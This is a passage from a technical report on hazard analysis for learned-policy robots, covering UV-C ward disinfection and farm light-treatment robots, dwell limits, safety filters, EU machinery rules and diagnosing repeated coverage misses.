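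Adam, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment*, separately modelled the riskiest case from MeSAPro, the approach from the side during a row change. They first presented the work at a conference in 2023. Their model represents a person, the robot and its object detector as three parts that advance in steps.

The person moves between a green zone more than 7 metres from the robot, a yellow zone from 3 to 7 metres, and a red zone within 3 metres. In the model, entering the red zone counts as an injury. The robot pauses if the detector picks up the person in the green or yellow zone. The robot spends about ten times as long treating rows as it does moving between them.

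The researchers varied how determined the person was to approach. A "deliberate" person always moves into the next zone. A "less aware" person enters the green and yellow zones with a probability of 0.7 each and the red zone with a probability of 0.5. For an "aware" person, the values are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3. They also compared three detectors:

| Detector | Chance of detection, green zone | Chance of detection, yellow zone | Probability of injury | Risk reduction |
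|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or not working | 0 | 0 | Above 0.1 | None |
| Normal | 0.4 | 0.7 | Above 0.01 | 10 times |
| High-performance | 0.99 | 0.99 | Roughly 0.001, inferred from the reduction | 100 times |

In functional safety, a tenfold reduction corresponds to safety integrity level (SIL) 1, and a hundredfold reduction to SIL 2. Greater awareness also lowered the probability of injury, but not enough to make the risk acceptable by itself. That conclusion depends on the settings, and a worker who has understood the training would probably step into the red zone far less often than 3 times in 10.

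The injury probabilities also cover only one situation, in which the person is in the red zone while the robot is changing rows. Each figure is the chance of this happening at a particular step. The figures exclude a person who stands next to the lamp while the robot treats a row. They are therefore useful for comparing detectors in that situation, but they aren't the chance that a visitor to the farm gets hurt.

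The detection chances are assumptions about possible products, so the next step was to build and test a detector. In *A Verification Methodology for Safety Assurance of RAS*, Adam, Anisi and Ribeiro (2025) fitted a Thorvald robot with a camera and a trained detector, which classified 94% of cases correctly in laboratory tests. This is well above the 70% threshold they take from the earlier study, but below the 99% assumed for the high-performance detector, so it doesn't establish a hundredfold reduction. Accuracy on a set of images also doesn't measure the chance of detecting someone who walks out from behind a row of plants at night. To support a 99% chance of detecting that person, a team would need about 300 independent approaches without a miss.

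### Seven metres or three

The two groups disagree about how close to the lamp a person must be to be harmed. Guevara and colleagues use 7 metres, whereas Adam and colleagues use 3 metres, which they attribute to MeSAPro's own 2021 report. A person 5 metres from the lamp therefore counts as injured in the first model but only as approaching danger in the second.

This affects likelihood as well as severity. With a boundary at 3 metres, the normal detector has two chances to detect someone, one in the green zone and one in the yellow. If the two are independent and the person is in each zone for one step, the probability of missing them both times is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. With a boundary at 7 metres, the detector has only the chance in the green zone, and the probability of a miss rises to 0.6. The analyst's choice of boundary therefore more than triples the chance of an injury, even though the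 detector is the same.

The boundary also affects when the lamp goes off. In the 2025 follow-up, the robot switches off its lamp for an untrained person in the yellow zone, but for a trained one it only sounds an alert and slows down. Guevara and colleagues would have it stop treatment for both. Neither distance is right for every lamp, so a farm could measure the irradiance at several distances, decide how long someone might realistically stay at each, and calculate the boundary from the exposure limit.

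### Putting numbers on learned parts

Both farm studies assign probabilities to people and trained detectors. Other analysts, such as Leveson and Thomas in STPA, instead rank hazards by their worst outcome.

There are good reasons to leave likelihood out of the rating. A likelihood estimate for a learned policy can become outdated with the next update, and a precise number based on assumptions can be mistaken for a measurement. Severity changes less often, since retraining the robot doesn't alter what UV-C does to an eye. And when the rating depends only on severity, a manufacturer under pressure to release a product can't lower it by claiming that the failure is rare.

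But a team that ignores likelihood cannot choose between two serious hazards. A policy that dwells beside a bed on 1 night in 10 gets the same rating as one that does so on 1 night in 1,000, so an improvement that prevents most of the injuries doesn't change the rating. Worst-case ratings also make it hard to decide between a better detector and more training for farm workers, a choice the farm models can help with. Their comparisons may be right even if the absolute probabilities are wrong, provided the team varies the doubtful settings and checks whether the better option stays the same.

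A sensible compromise is to assume that the learned part fails and estimate only the rest. In the ward, this means setting the chance of an overstay to 1. The chance of an injury is then 1/20 × 1/2, or 1 in 40 nights, which is High for a serious injury. If the hospital adds a simple motion sensor that cuts the lamp's power and fails to do so 1 time in 100, the chance falls to 1 in 4,000. This is the same figure as before, but without any claim about the policy. It still depends on the sensor working in the situations that confuse the policy, and a motion sensor might well overlook a sleeping patient.

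This approach is less helpful on the farm, because the trained detector is the main protection. Assuming that it always fails gives the same injury probability as having no detector, above 0.1, and the farm would then need some other way to keep people out of the tunnel. A farmer who wants to count the detector as protection has to assign it a failure probability, and the 300 staged approaches are probably the minimum needed to justify one. They should take place at night, with people of different heights, and many should be from the side.

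## Risk controls and the new failures they can cause

ISO 12100 puts safe design first, then guards, then warnings and instructions. Each step depends on more things going right than the one before. Unlike a wide doorway, a motion sensor can malfunction, and a sign on the door works only if people read it. For a robot that dwells too long or misses areas, any of these measures can also cause a failure missing from the original analysis.

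The design of one disinfection robot, Smart Cleaner 3.0, shows how a risk control can cause a new failure. *Design of a Dual-Function Autonomous Disinfection Robot with Safety Filter-Based Motion Control* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot 20 centimetres narrower than its predecessor, so there are fewer gaps where it can get stuck. Cao and colleagues also chose UV-C lamps with a wavelength of 222 nanometres, which they consider much safer for skin and eyes than the usual 254. But the lamps are rated at 0.2 mW/cm², a fifth of the example lamp's irradiance. To reach the ward's target of 30 mJ/cm², each cell would need 150 seconds instead of 30, and the whole ward would take two and a half hours, which could delay its opening.

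### A limit on dwelling

A guard against dwelling too long should run outside the learned policy, so that it still works when the policy is wrong. In the ward, a short hand-written program could add up the seconds of treatment in each cell. At 60 seconds, it would switch off the lamp and block the "stay" action until the robot had left the cell. The count should cover the whole run, because a timer that restarted at every visit would let the robot leave for a second and come back for another minute.

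On the night a linen trolley held the robot in one corridor cell for 300 seconds, nine other cells went untreated. With the limit, the robot leaves that cell after 60 seconds and has 1,740 seconds left, enough for 58 other cells, so it treats 59 in total and misses one.

This assumes the robot can leave. If the trolley blocks its way out, the program can only switch off the lamp, which saves battery, but the robot still can't reach the other cells.

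The limit can also force the robot to move on before a cell is done. Suppose the lamp has faded to 0.4 mW/cm², so a full dose takes 75 seconds, and the robot uses a light sensor to stay at each cell until the dose is complete. Without the limit, it can finish 24 cells in its 1,800 seconds. With the limit, it treats 30 cells for 60 seconds each and gives each one 24 mJ/cm². No cell reaches the 30 mJ/cm² target, so coverage falls from 40% to zero.

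A limit on dose instead of time would avoid this, but it would be slow to stop a stuck robot with a faded lamp, because the lamp would take longer to reach the limit. It makes sense to use a dose limit to protect equipment and a time limit to protect the schedule. The robot could also measure its lamp's output before each run. If the output is too low, the robot could treat only the bedside cells, with a longer time limit, and leave the corridor to the cleaners.

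The program also depends on an accurate estimate of which cell the robot is in. If it uses the same position estimate as the policy, the error caused by the steel cabinet will affect it too, and it won't detect the double stay in cell 41.

A simpler guard is to run the lamp only while the robot moves, as on MeSAPro's strawberry robot. The ward robot would then have to treat each cell while driving slowly through it. This control can also fail, because the robot in front of the trolley keeps approaching and backing off, which keeps its lamp on. The program would have to check that the robot is reaching new cells, not just that it is moving.

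### A lamp cut-off for people

The lamp also has to go off when someone walks in. *Building Safer Robots* (Woodman, Winfield and colleagues, 2012) describes a safety layer that could do this. Its rules come directly from the hazard analysis, and it can restrict the motors whatever the robot's main controller commands. Each rule compares sensor readings with set limits and accounts for the estimated reliability of those readings.

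The required confidence depends on the risk. In one example, a robot must slow down near people while it carries something. Woodman and colleagues multiply a severity weight of 1.5 by a weight of 0.5 for direct harm to one person, which gives a required confidence of 0.75. The robot may move at full speed only if it is at least 75% confident that nobody is there, and it must slow down if it is at least 25% confident that someone is. They chose the weights by judgement, so the exact values matter less than the principle that weak evidence of a person is enough to trigger the safe action. If the calculation requires 100% confidence, the designers must change the design.

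A sensitive cut-off produces false alarms. Suppose a curtain beside cell 42 moves in the draught from an air vent, and the sensor registers it as a person. The lamp switches off there every night, so the control that protects the nurse also makes the robot miss that cell repeatedly.

Real interruptions leave gaps too. If a nurse walks in after 12 of a cell's 30 seconds, the robot has to return for the other 18. Software that restarts the cell from zero wastes 12 seconds, and with no battery reserve, the last cell of the night then gets only 18 seconds. Counting the first 12 seconds avoids this loss because doses add up. But if the nurse touched the bedside table, restarting from zero is safer.

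Rules can also conflict. If one rule makes the robot leave a cell after 60 seconds and another makes it stand still near people, a nurse next to the robot can leave it unable to obey both. Woodman and colleagues check for contradictory rules as part of their design process and test whether the robot still finishes its tasks in reasonable time. In the ward, the time limit could pause whenever the lamp is off because someone is nearby.

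An emergency stop reduces coverage more than a cut-off does if someone has to restart the robot. If the stop triggers after 20 cells and nobody restarts the robot, the other 40 stay untreated.

### Finding and treating what the robot missed

The first control for missed areas is the independent dose measurement identified in the STPA example. Small UV-C sensors on the bedside tables could send each measured dose to the fleet software, which would compare it with the fixed list.

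The sensors can also be wrong. A magazine covering a sensor makes a treated table look untreated, which wastes only a few minutes of a cleaner's time. A sensor on the bright side of a table is more dangerous, because it records a full dose while the call bell behind it stays in shadow. The hospital should therefore place each sensor at the darkest spot that patients touch.

Once the software has identified the cells that are below their required dose, a fixed, hand-written routine can drive the robot to each of them in turn after the policy ends its run. This directly addresses the case where a policy skips a distant cell because the trip would reduce its total reward.

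The sweep needs battery charge, and the example robot has none to spare. After a 300-second overstay, the sweep has nine cells to cover and needs 270 seconds of reserve charge. With the 60-second limit, it has only one cell to cover and needs 30 seconds. A manufacturer that adds both controls can therefore use a much smaller battery than one that adds only the sweep.

The sweep also sends the robot back to whatever caused the miss. If a chair blocks cell 42, a robot that keeps trying to reach the cell will dwell in front of it. One attempt per cell, with its own time limit, is probably enough before the robot lists the cell for the staff.

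The last control is that list of untreated surfaces. "Bed 4: bedside table not treated, wipe by hand" is more useful than "59 of 60 cells complete" because a cleaner can act on it without knowing what a cell is. But if the list includes nine patches of corridor every morning, people will stop reading it, so the surfaces around beds should come first. The list should also include surfaces that no sensor measured, in line with the STPA constraint on reports.

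### Keep-out zones

If the robot keeps getting stuck in the same corridor cell, the quickest remedy is to mark that cell off limits. The table compares this with the other controls over 30 nights, assuming that the trolley is in the cell on three nights, that the robot can always leave when its time is up, and that it can reach the rest of the ward without using that cell.

| Control | Cells missed on a trolley night | Total misses in 30 nights |
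|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 27 |
| 60-second limit | 1 | 3 |
| Sweep with 30 seconds of reserve | 8 | 24 |
| Limit and sweep with 30 seconds of reserve | 0 | 0 |
| Keep-out zone | 1 | 30 |

The keep-out zone causes more misses than having no control, because the robot skips the cell even on the 27 nights without a trolley. Its one advantage is that the miss is predictable, so the hospital can make it a planned exclusion by adding the cell to a cleaner's round. But if an installer draws the zone on the robot's map and tells nobody, the cell is missed permanently. Risk-map planning, which treats the riskiest cells as obstacles, can have the same effect.

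Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Failing Gracefully*, a paper on household robots, that no-go zones restrict a robot more than necessary and make it less efficient. Their planner instead gives each position a penalty equal to the probability that a failure there would harm something nearby, multiplied by the severity of that harm. A weight sets how much the penalty counts relative to travel efficiency.

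In the ward, such a penalty could discourage the robot from waiting or turning in front of the fire exit while still allowing it to treat the cell there. But if an engineer sets the penalty's weight too high, the robot avoids the cell completely, which creates a keep-out zone that isn't marked on any map.

### Evidence on safety filters

A safety filter checks each command just before the robot carries it out and replaces any that looks unsafe. Three recent experiments measured how a filter affects both safety and task performance.

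| Study | Setting | Learned policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Cleaner 3.0 (2025) | Real robot in a cluttered laboratory | No |
| Battery recycling (2026) | Simulated robot arm | Yes |
| Sweeping between seats (2026) | Real extendable arm | No |

Smart Cleaner uses standard hand-written methods to plan its route. Its filter is based on Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which calculates

V = min_d max_u min_t l(x(t))

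Here x(t) is the robot's position and heading at time t, and l is its distance from the nearest obstacle, which is negative inside the obstacle. The calculation assumes that the robot chooses the steering and speed u that keep it as far from obstacles as possible, while disturbances d, such as wheel slip, push it as close as their limits allow. V is therefore the smallest distance over the next few seconds in the worst case. If V is zero or less, the robot may no longer be able to avoid a collision. The filter repeats the calculation ten times a second and takes over the steering when the robot reaches the edge of the safe region.

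Cao, Wu and colleagues sent the robot to six disinfection points in a room with aisles as narrow as 63 centimetres. They ran it ten times with the filter and ten times without.

| | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a collision | 100% | 10% |
| Disinfection points covered | 43.3% | 96.7% |
| Average time | 15.1 min | 12.7 min |

The coverage figures correspond to 26 and 58 of 60 visits. In this room, safety and coverage improved together, presumably because collisions had been keeping the robot from its goals. But the filter is supposed to guarantee a collision-free path, and the robot still collided in one of the ten runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be as high as 39%. The guarantee holds only if the robot senses every obstacle and disturbances stay within the assumed limits. The study counted points reached, not doses, so it provides little evidence about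 dwelling.

The battery study is more relevant to learned policies. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) used OpenVLA, a trained model that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The hazard was that the arm might short-circuit a charged battery by carrying a metal object close to both terminals. The filter predicted the object's position three steps ahead and rejected any command that would bring it too close.

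The researchers compared four fallback actions, meaning what the arm does after the filter rejects a command. These are the results for a rule that keeps the object at least 10 millimetres from each terminal, with 192 runs per row:

| Fallback | Task completed | Runs with a hazard | Commands rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 44.8% | 26.9% | None |
| Hold still | 14.6% | 4.7% | 21.2% |
| Retreat from the terminals | 44.3% | 1.6% | 1.7% |
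| Smallest correction that satisfies the rule | 45.3% | 15.6% | 1.6% |
| First acceptable option from a list close to the original command | 51.6% | 35.9% | 4.0% |

Holding still cut task completion by two thirds and was no safer than retreating. The high share of rejected commands suggests that the arm was getting stuck. When the arm holds still, the fixed policy receives nearly the same input at the next step, so it is likely to repeat the command that the filter has just rejected. A ward robot that stops in front of a trolley could get stuck in the same way and dwell there until its battery runs out. Retreating changes the input, so the policy may choose a different command.

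Small changes to the command also worked badly, because the object stayed close to the edge of the forbidden area. The last row has more hazards than without any filter, though the increase is only borderline for this number of runs. With two other rules, the same fallback left fewer hazards than no filter but many more than retreating did.

The filter received exact positions from the simulator. When the researchers introduced errors of typically 10 millimetres in the object's size, the share of runs with a hazard rose from 1.6% to 12%. Separate errors of 20 millimetres in the positions of the two terminals raised it only to 9.4%. If the object's size is underestimated, every distance looks larger than it is, whereas separate position errors can partly cancel out. The steel cabinet in the ward causes the first kind of problem because it shifts every position estimate in the same direction.

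A control that reacts only to contact would not have helped. In a related test, two thirds of the hazardous events involved no contact, and a contact monitor left the hazard rate unchanged and reduced task success. A bumper on a UV-C robot has the same limitation, because the light can injure someone metres away.

The sweeping experiment is closest to cleaning. Cai, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Control of a Hyper-redundant Robot via Adaptive Weighted Control Barrier Functions*, built a five-segment arm that extends and bends to clean between rows of lecture-hall seats. Its filter changes each command just enough to keep the whole arm out of a 20-millimetre safety band around the barriers that stand in for the seats. The researchers compared the filtered controller, which followed a fixed path of parallel passes, with two people using a joystick.

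| Who controlled the arm | Target area covered | Safety band covered |
|---|---|---|
| Bolder operator | 83.2% | 22.9% |
| More cautious operator | 78.9% | 7.3% |
| Filtered controller, arm moving as two sections | 80.1% | 0% |
| Filtered controller, all five segments | 84.6% | 0% |

As expected, the bolder operator covered more but intruded further into the safety band than the cautious one. Both also touched the barriers. The operators could move the arm only as two sections, so the fair comparison is with the third row. There, the controller covered slightly more than the cautious operator and slightly less than the bold one. Its higher coverage with all five segments is partly due to the arm being more flexible.

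It is harder to say how much of this is due to the filter, because the researchers did not run the same path without it and ran each version of the controller only once. In earlier tests around obstacles, friction and bending made the real arm move differently from the model, so it crossed its safety boundary by an estimated 20 to 41 millimetres, depending on the settings. A ward robot with a similar filter would need a safety margin based on measurements of the real machine.

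None of these experiments tested a learned coverage policy on a real robot. They support adding a filter outside the policy and thinking carefully about its fallback action, but they can't show how many cells a filtered ward robot would miss.

### Retraining and change rules

Filters and limits do not remove the cause of a bad decision. If the policy skips a far cell because of its reward, the team can address the cause by correcting the reward and retraining. This is part of the first step in the ISO order because it changes the design. But after each retraining, the team has to recheck every FMEA row that concerns the policy.

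It also has to recheck the other controls, even if nobody has changed them. Suppose the retrained policy treats the far cell but now hesitates at doorways, and it reaches the 60-second limit in ten cells every night. Each of these stays takes 30 extra seconds, so the robot misses ten other cells. Coverage is still only 83%, even though the limit works as designed. The number of times each control activates per night is therefore one of the first things to compare between versions.

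Filter settings may not carry over to a new policy either. When Cao, Song and colleagues applied the same 10-millimetre rule to a second policy that carried a bowl, retreating reduced the share of hazardous runs only from 9.4% to 6.2%, whereas it had removed almost all of the hazard with the original policy. They recommend readjusting the margin whenever the shape of the carried object changes.

A manufacturer can write down in advance what each kind of change requires. For the ward, the rules might look like this:

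| Change | What to check again |
|---|---|
| New policy version | Every analysis row about the policy, doses per cell over whole runs, how often each limit steps in |
| New person detector | Staged approaches by people, false alarms near each bed |
| New lamp | Dwell limits, treatment times, distances at which people are safe |
| Moved beds or furniture | The cell list, keep-out zones, surfaces that need wiping by hand |

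It is also sensible to try a new version in one ward first and keep the old version ready to reinstall. The way an update reaches the robot can itself affect safety. UL Solutions' *UVC Disinfection Robots*, which describes a voluntary certification scheme, includes a separate standard for remote software updates.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

In Europe, some of these questions will soon fall under *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, which replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006 on 20 January 2027. It excludes many household appliances, probably including most home robot vacuums, but is likely to cover professional cleaning and disinfection robots. Unlike ISO 12100, it also protects property, domestic animals and the environment in some cases, which matters for crop robots.

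The strictest rule on learning systems applies to those that perform safety functions, meaning functions that carry out a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* requires an outside body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, as well as machines with such systems built in. A person detector that switches off the ward robot's lamp and keeps learning on site would clearly need this assessment. It is less clear whether the phrase covers a detector that learned everything before delivery and does not change afterwards.

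The policy that chooses the next cell is harder to classify. A UK government memorandum in the Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026) says that AI used only for performance, efficiency or convenience does not perform a safety function. A policy that plans a floor scrubber's route fits that description. A disinfection robot's maker could argue that its policy does too, even though a missed bedside table can be a serious hazard. Manufacturers also have a reason to put the lamp cut-off and the dwell limit in fixed, hand-written code, since the rule on self-evolving systems would then not apply to those controls.

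The Digital Omnibus on AI, an EU law in force since 27 July 2026, moves the technical rules for high-risk AI in machines from the AI Act into the Machinery Regulation, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains. The European Commission has to write these rules, which must apply from 2 August 2028, according to the memorandum. They will add requirements for risk management, training data, documentation, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The UK government expects that few machines currently meet the high-risk threshold.

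Retraining a robot changes its software, which can count as a "substantial modification". It counts only if the manufacturer did not plan for the change, the change creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and certain further protection becomes necessary. This protection could be a new guard or protective device that requires changes to the safety control system. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025), those who modify machinery will have to assess the risk.

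A monthly policy update that the manufacturer planned and assessed in advance would therefore not be a substantial modification. If a hospital's contractor retrained the policy without the manufacturer's involvement, that could be one. But if the retrained robot started to skip a bedside table and a cleaner wiped it by hand instead, no new guard would be needed. The change would then probably fall outside the definition, even though the same miss had a severity of 9 in the FMEA.

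## What repeated coverage failures reveal

Even with a dwell limit and a final sweep, the ward robot will sometimes miss a cell. A single miss could have almost any cause, such as a nurse who stood in the way for a minute. If the robot misses the same cell night after night, chance is an unlikely explanation, and the pattern of misses helps identify the cause.

### How unlikely a run of misses is

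Suppose the robot misses each cell on 5% of nights, which is three cells a night on average, and every miss is independent of all the others. The chance that it misses cell 42 on four particular nights in a row is

0.05⁴ = 0.00000625, or about 6 in a million

Any of the 60 cells could have such a run, so the chance that at least one does is about 60 times higher, or 4 in 10,000.

The more common lasting causes are, the more likely it is that a run has one. Suppose 1 ward in 100 contains something like the steel cabinet, which makes the robot miss one cell every night. Among a million wards, 10,000 would then have a four-night run for that reason, and about 370 would have one by chance. The odds that a given four-night run has a lasting cause would be about 27 to 1.

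These figures are for four particular nights. In a 30-night month, a four-night run can start on any of 27 nights, and the chance of a coincidental run in one ward rises to about 1%. For a manufacturer with 100 such wards, the chance of at least one such run is about 62%. If the manufacturer waits for six misses in a row, the chance of a coincidence anywhere in the fleet falls to about 0.2%. This threshold is only for deciding when to look for a cause, and a cleaner should still wipe the bedside table after the first miss.

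The calculation assumes that all cells are equally easy to miss, which is rarely true. If the three misses a night all come from six awkward cells, each missed half the time, the chance that at least one of them is missed four nights in a row is 32%. The team should still investigate such a run, because the cells' awkwardness is a lasting cause of misses.

The nights may not be independent either. A chair left in the same place from Monday to Thursday causes four misses in a row, so a "lasting" cause may have lasted only four days. By contrast, an empty battery that makes the robot miss nine cells in one night doesn't make a four-night run of misses more likely, as long as the nights are independent.

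Simulation allows a stricter test because it can repeat the same night many times. In *RoboVAST*, Pasch, Wiest and colleagues (2026) varied the maps, routes, obstacles, sensor noise and software settings of a simulated indoor robot. They created 5,480 set-ups and ran each 20 times to separate systematic failures from random ones. If a set-up fails all 20 times, its true failure rate is at least 86%, with 95% confidence. A ward team could replay a bad night in the same way. If the robot misses cell 42 every night in the ward but never in the simulation, the simulated ward probably lacks the cause.

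### Telling the causes apart

Makers of home robots already use a simple version of this diagnosis. Ecovacs' *What should I do if the robot misses areas during cleaning?*, a support page updated in April 2026, begins with a check of whether the robot always misses the same area. If so, the owner should look for a threshold or carpet higher than 2 centimetres, or a map setting that makes the robot avoid a carpet. If the missed areas vary, the owner should tidy up and stop following the robot around, because the robot may be avoiding them.

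A hospital needs a few more categories.

| Misses follow | Likely cause | Test | Entry to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A place | An object or surface at the site, or a forgotten keep-out zone | Send a different robot, then move or cover the suspected object | The site survey, and the occurrence rating for that cause |
| A time of day | Visitors, daylight or staff routines | Start the run two hours later | The operating domain, and assumptions about who is present |
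| A software version | Retraining or a changed setting | Alternate the old and new versions in the same ward | Every row about the policy, and the tests required for updates |
| One robot in a fleet | A dirty or shifted sensor, or a worn part | Swap two robots between wards | The row for that part, and how often staff inspect it |
| The end of the battery | An earlier overstay, or an ageing battery | Fully charge the robot and give it only the last ten cells | The effect and severity of dwelling too long, and the battery reserve |

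If each ward has its own robot, a fault in the robot and a problem in the ward can cause the same repeated misses, and they are hard to tell apart until someone swaps two robots. If the misses stay in the ward, the cause is probably there, and if they move with the robot, the cause is probably in the robot. If they stop altogether, a technician may have cleaned or recalibrated a sensor during the swap.

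How long the swap has to last depends on how often the cause acts. If it acts every night, two more misses in a row are good evidence, since chance alone would produce them only 1 time in 400. If it acts on half of all nights, a robot with the cause still present would have four clean nights in a row 1 time in 16. Over five nights, that chance falls to 1 in 32.

A fixed policy often treats the cells in roughly the same order, so the last cell treated before the battery runs out is also in a fixed place. As the battery ages, the gap spreads backwards along the route, which a cabinet wouldn't cause. With 3% of its capacity gone, the example battery lasts 1,746 seconds, enough for 58 cells. With 10% gone, it lasts long enough for only 54. If the robot ends its run with charge left and a distant cell untreated, the reward is a more likely cause than the battery.

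Varying the order of visits helps to show whether a robot misses a point because of its location or because its battery runs low. The robot in *Sobi* (2021) patrolled one floor of a building by driving between fixed points at random. If such a robot kept missing the same point, the order of its visits would be an unlikely cause.

A fault that depends on how long a robot has been running can look like one that depends on the time of day. *AutoInspect* (Staniaszek, Flatscher and colleagues, 2024) describes a four-legged inspection robot that worked at a British robotics test facility for 49 days. Several interventions were due to a bug in its localisation software that appeared only after long periods of operation, when the computer heated up and slowed down. The researchers say they might not have found it in a shorter deployment. If a ward robot that always starts at 8 pm had the same bug,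 staff would see it miss cells around midnight. Starting it at 10 pm would show whether the misses move to 2 am.

The same researchers then ran the robot for 35 days in the hall of the JET fusion reactor. Its software sometimes shut down when operators reconnected to it, which they did more often at JET because building work kept changing the schedule. The researchers suspect that the same bug caused three earlier shutdowns that they could not explain at the time. Failures that coincide with staff working hours can therefore come from the software rather than from people blocking the robot.

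Software version problems cannot be diagnosed without version records. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* reports that a cleaning robot in a pedestrian underpass in Ulm removed all ten coffee spills in November 2024 but spread the coffee around in June 2025. The second test took place in public and covered nearly twice the area. The researchers had not systematically recorded the software versions, so nobody can determine whether an update contributed.

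In a fleet that learns continuously, each run's record needs the policy's version number as well as the date. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) trained up to 96 robots to handle objects, using one shared policy that improved as they worked. Individual robots could be running different versions at the same moment, so the date alone wouldn't identify the version used in a run.

Fleet averages also hide a single bad robot. In the 96-robot run, a local fault occurred every 22 minutes on average, or about once every 35 hours per robot. If one robot had ten times as many faults as each of the others, the fleet average would fall only from 22 minutes to about 20.

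### What the misses show about the analysis

A robot can repeatedly miss a cell by design, for example because an Ecovacs owner has set the carpet there to "avoid", so the team should check the list of planned exclusions first. If the cell isn't on the list, something in the hazard analysis was probably wrong.

One possible cause of repeated misses is a false assumption about the site. In the earlier FMEA example, the occurrence rating of 2 was based on the assumption that few wards contain a cabinet that causes lidar errors. If the same miss occurs in three of the first ten wards, the rating is too low. The team should also check other rows that rely on the same assumption. For example, if the floor is cluttered every evening, the note that staff are supposed to clear it is unreliable for the trolley, the visitor's chair and anything else on wheels.

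The detection rating may also have been too low, meaning too optimistic. That depends on whether anyone knew about the misses. If the staff found each one by morning and wiped the table, the detection rating was fair, and the team should revise the occurrence rating and remove the cause.

Suppose a robot misses the same area four nights in a row and nobody notices, although the analysis assumed that the check finds 90% of misses. If the check had an independent 90% chance of finding the miss each night, it would overlook all four only 1 time in 10,000. More likely, it can't detect this kind of miss at all. An average detection rate over all causes would hide this, so each cause needs its own detection rating.

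The third possibility is that nobody measured the feedback and, in STPA terms, a controller inferred that its command had worked. Murphy, Manzini and Peres give an example from another field in *Analysis Of Human Errors In Small Uncrewed Aerial Systems*. They studied 34 drone missions after Hurricane Ian in 2022, in which squads photographed and filmed the damage. Four missions failed to deliver what the emergency managers needed. On one of them, the squad forgot to turn on data recording and didn't notice during its post-flight check that there was no data.

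On the other three missions, a software bug left the squads without usable data. These were on three consecutive days, so this was also a repeated failure. Murphy and colleagues count them as human errors because the squads did not fly again with different software. A hazard analyst would also ask why news of the bug on the first day did not prevent the failure on the third.

The people who received the data found most of the errors, not the pilots, who were tired and eager to hand the data over. In the ward, the nurse who prepares the bed may be better placed to check the dose readings than whoever started the robot.

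When there are many robots, software can help sort their failures. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) uses language models to group recurring failures, including those of robots navigating in offices. Grouping could show, for example, that 40 separate complaints are all about glass doors, but it only works for failures that left a trace in the data.

### When the log shows no misses

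The main objection to analysing patterns at all is that the log shares the robot's position error. Next to the steel cabinet, it shows complete coverage every night, so the four-night run of misses never appears and statistics cannot find it. A month of logs showing complete coverage may even make the staff more confident.

A disinfection robot's records can be complete and still be wrong. IFR's *Disinfection Robots* lists "reliable documentation" among the advantages of these machines, which is fair in the sense that they fill in the form every time.

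One partial solution is to record how uncertain each entry is. *Estimating the Coverage Measure and the Area Explored by a Line-Sweep Sensor* (2023) starts from a range of possible robot positions. A point that the robot's sensor would have covered from every possible position gets the interval [1, 1]. A point that it would have covered from only some of them gets [0, 1], meaning that it may or may not have been covered. In the ward, a cleaner could wipe every surface with an uncertain entry. This works only while the true position lies within the assumed range. If the software assumes an error of at most 20 centimetres and the cabinet shifts the estimate by a whole cell, cell 42 still wrongly gets [1, 1].

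A test in a Munich park, from the same benchmarking project as the Ulm underpass, shows how far a robot's log can differ from an outside count. The researchers scattered cigarette butts and bottle caps on the grass and let a cleaning robot collect them for 41 minutes. The robot logged 219 collected items. The researchers counted 23, but their figures add up only if this includes 7 items the robot missed, so it apparently collected 16.

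The two counts measured different things. The log included all the litter that was already in the park, as well as some rotten leaves that the software misidentified as cigarette butts. It was a reasonable record of the robot's workload, but without a total for comparison, it couldn't show what was left on the grass. Most misses happened because the robot avoided people and so bypassed the litter near them.

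In a hospital, dosimeter strips can serve the same purpose as the scattered bottle caps. Rodgers and colleagues put strips next to their plates of bacteria, so the two measures can be compared. On the 18 plates in shaded or high places, bacteria fell by the required amount on 13, but only 5 strips showed a dose of at least 50 mJ/cm². The robot had therefore disinfected at least eight places where the strip showed less than that dose. For a ward team, this is the better kind of error because it leads only to some unnecessary wiping.

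The colours on these strips marked doses below 25 mJ/cm² and doses of 50, 75 and 100 mJ/cm². The strips would reveal a cell that gets no light, but they are too coarse to tell 27 mJ/cm² from the ward's target of 30.

Where staff put the strips matters as much as how many they use. If they put six strips in randomly chosen cells each night, they have a 10% chance per night of testing cell 42 and would need 29 nights to reach a 95% chance of finding the miss. If the ward has 12 bedside tables and staff test six each night in rotation, they find it within two nights. But they would then never find a repeated miss in a cell without a table, so one or two strips should still go in random cells.

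Fluorescent markers are suitable for testing robots that scrub or wipe. Someone dabs a transparent gel on a surface before cleaning and returns afterwards with a hand lamp that makes any remaining gel glow. The method can't test a UV-C robot, because UV-C light doesn't remove the gel.

Surface samples measure whether microbes survive, which is what matters to patients, but they are less good at finding a missed cell. In the study by Chen and colleagues, about one surface in six grew no bacteria before the robot arrived, so a clean sample doesn't prove that the robot treated that surface. The study also had no control samples, so some bacteria may have come from handling in the laboratory. Rodgers and colleagues avoided the first problem by using plates that start with a known, very large number of bacteria.

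### Surfaces that a hospital robot missed

Chen and colleagues also provide the best field evidence of misses that recur in the same places. The table sorts their 51 zero readings by surface. Each surface had 30 readings, one per patient stay. "Direct" means that the light struck the surface head-on, with nothing in the way.

| Surface | Direct light | No measured dose |
|---|---|---|
| Call bell | 30 of 30 | 0 |
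| Light switch | 30 of 30 | 0 |
| Bedside chair | 23 of 30 | 1 |
| Bed rail | 0 of 30 | 6 |
| Suction machine | 0 of 30 | 7 |
| Telephone | 0 of 30 | 8 |
| TV remote control | 0 of 30 | 8 |
| Bedside table | 0 of 30 | 9 |
| Bathroom door handle | 12 of 30 | 12 |

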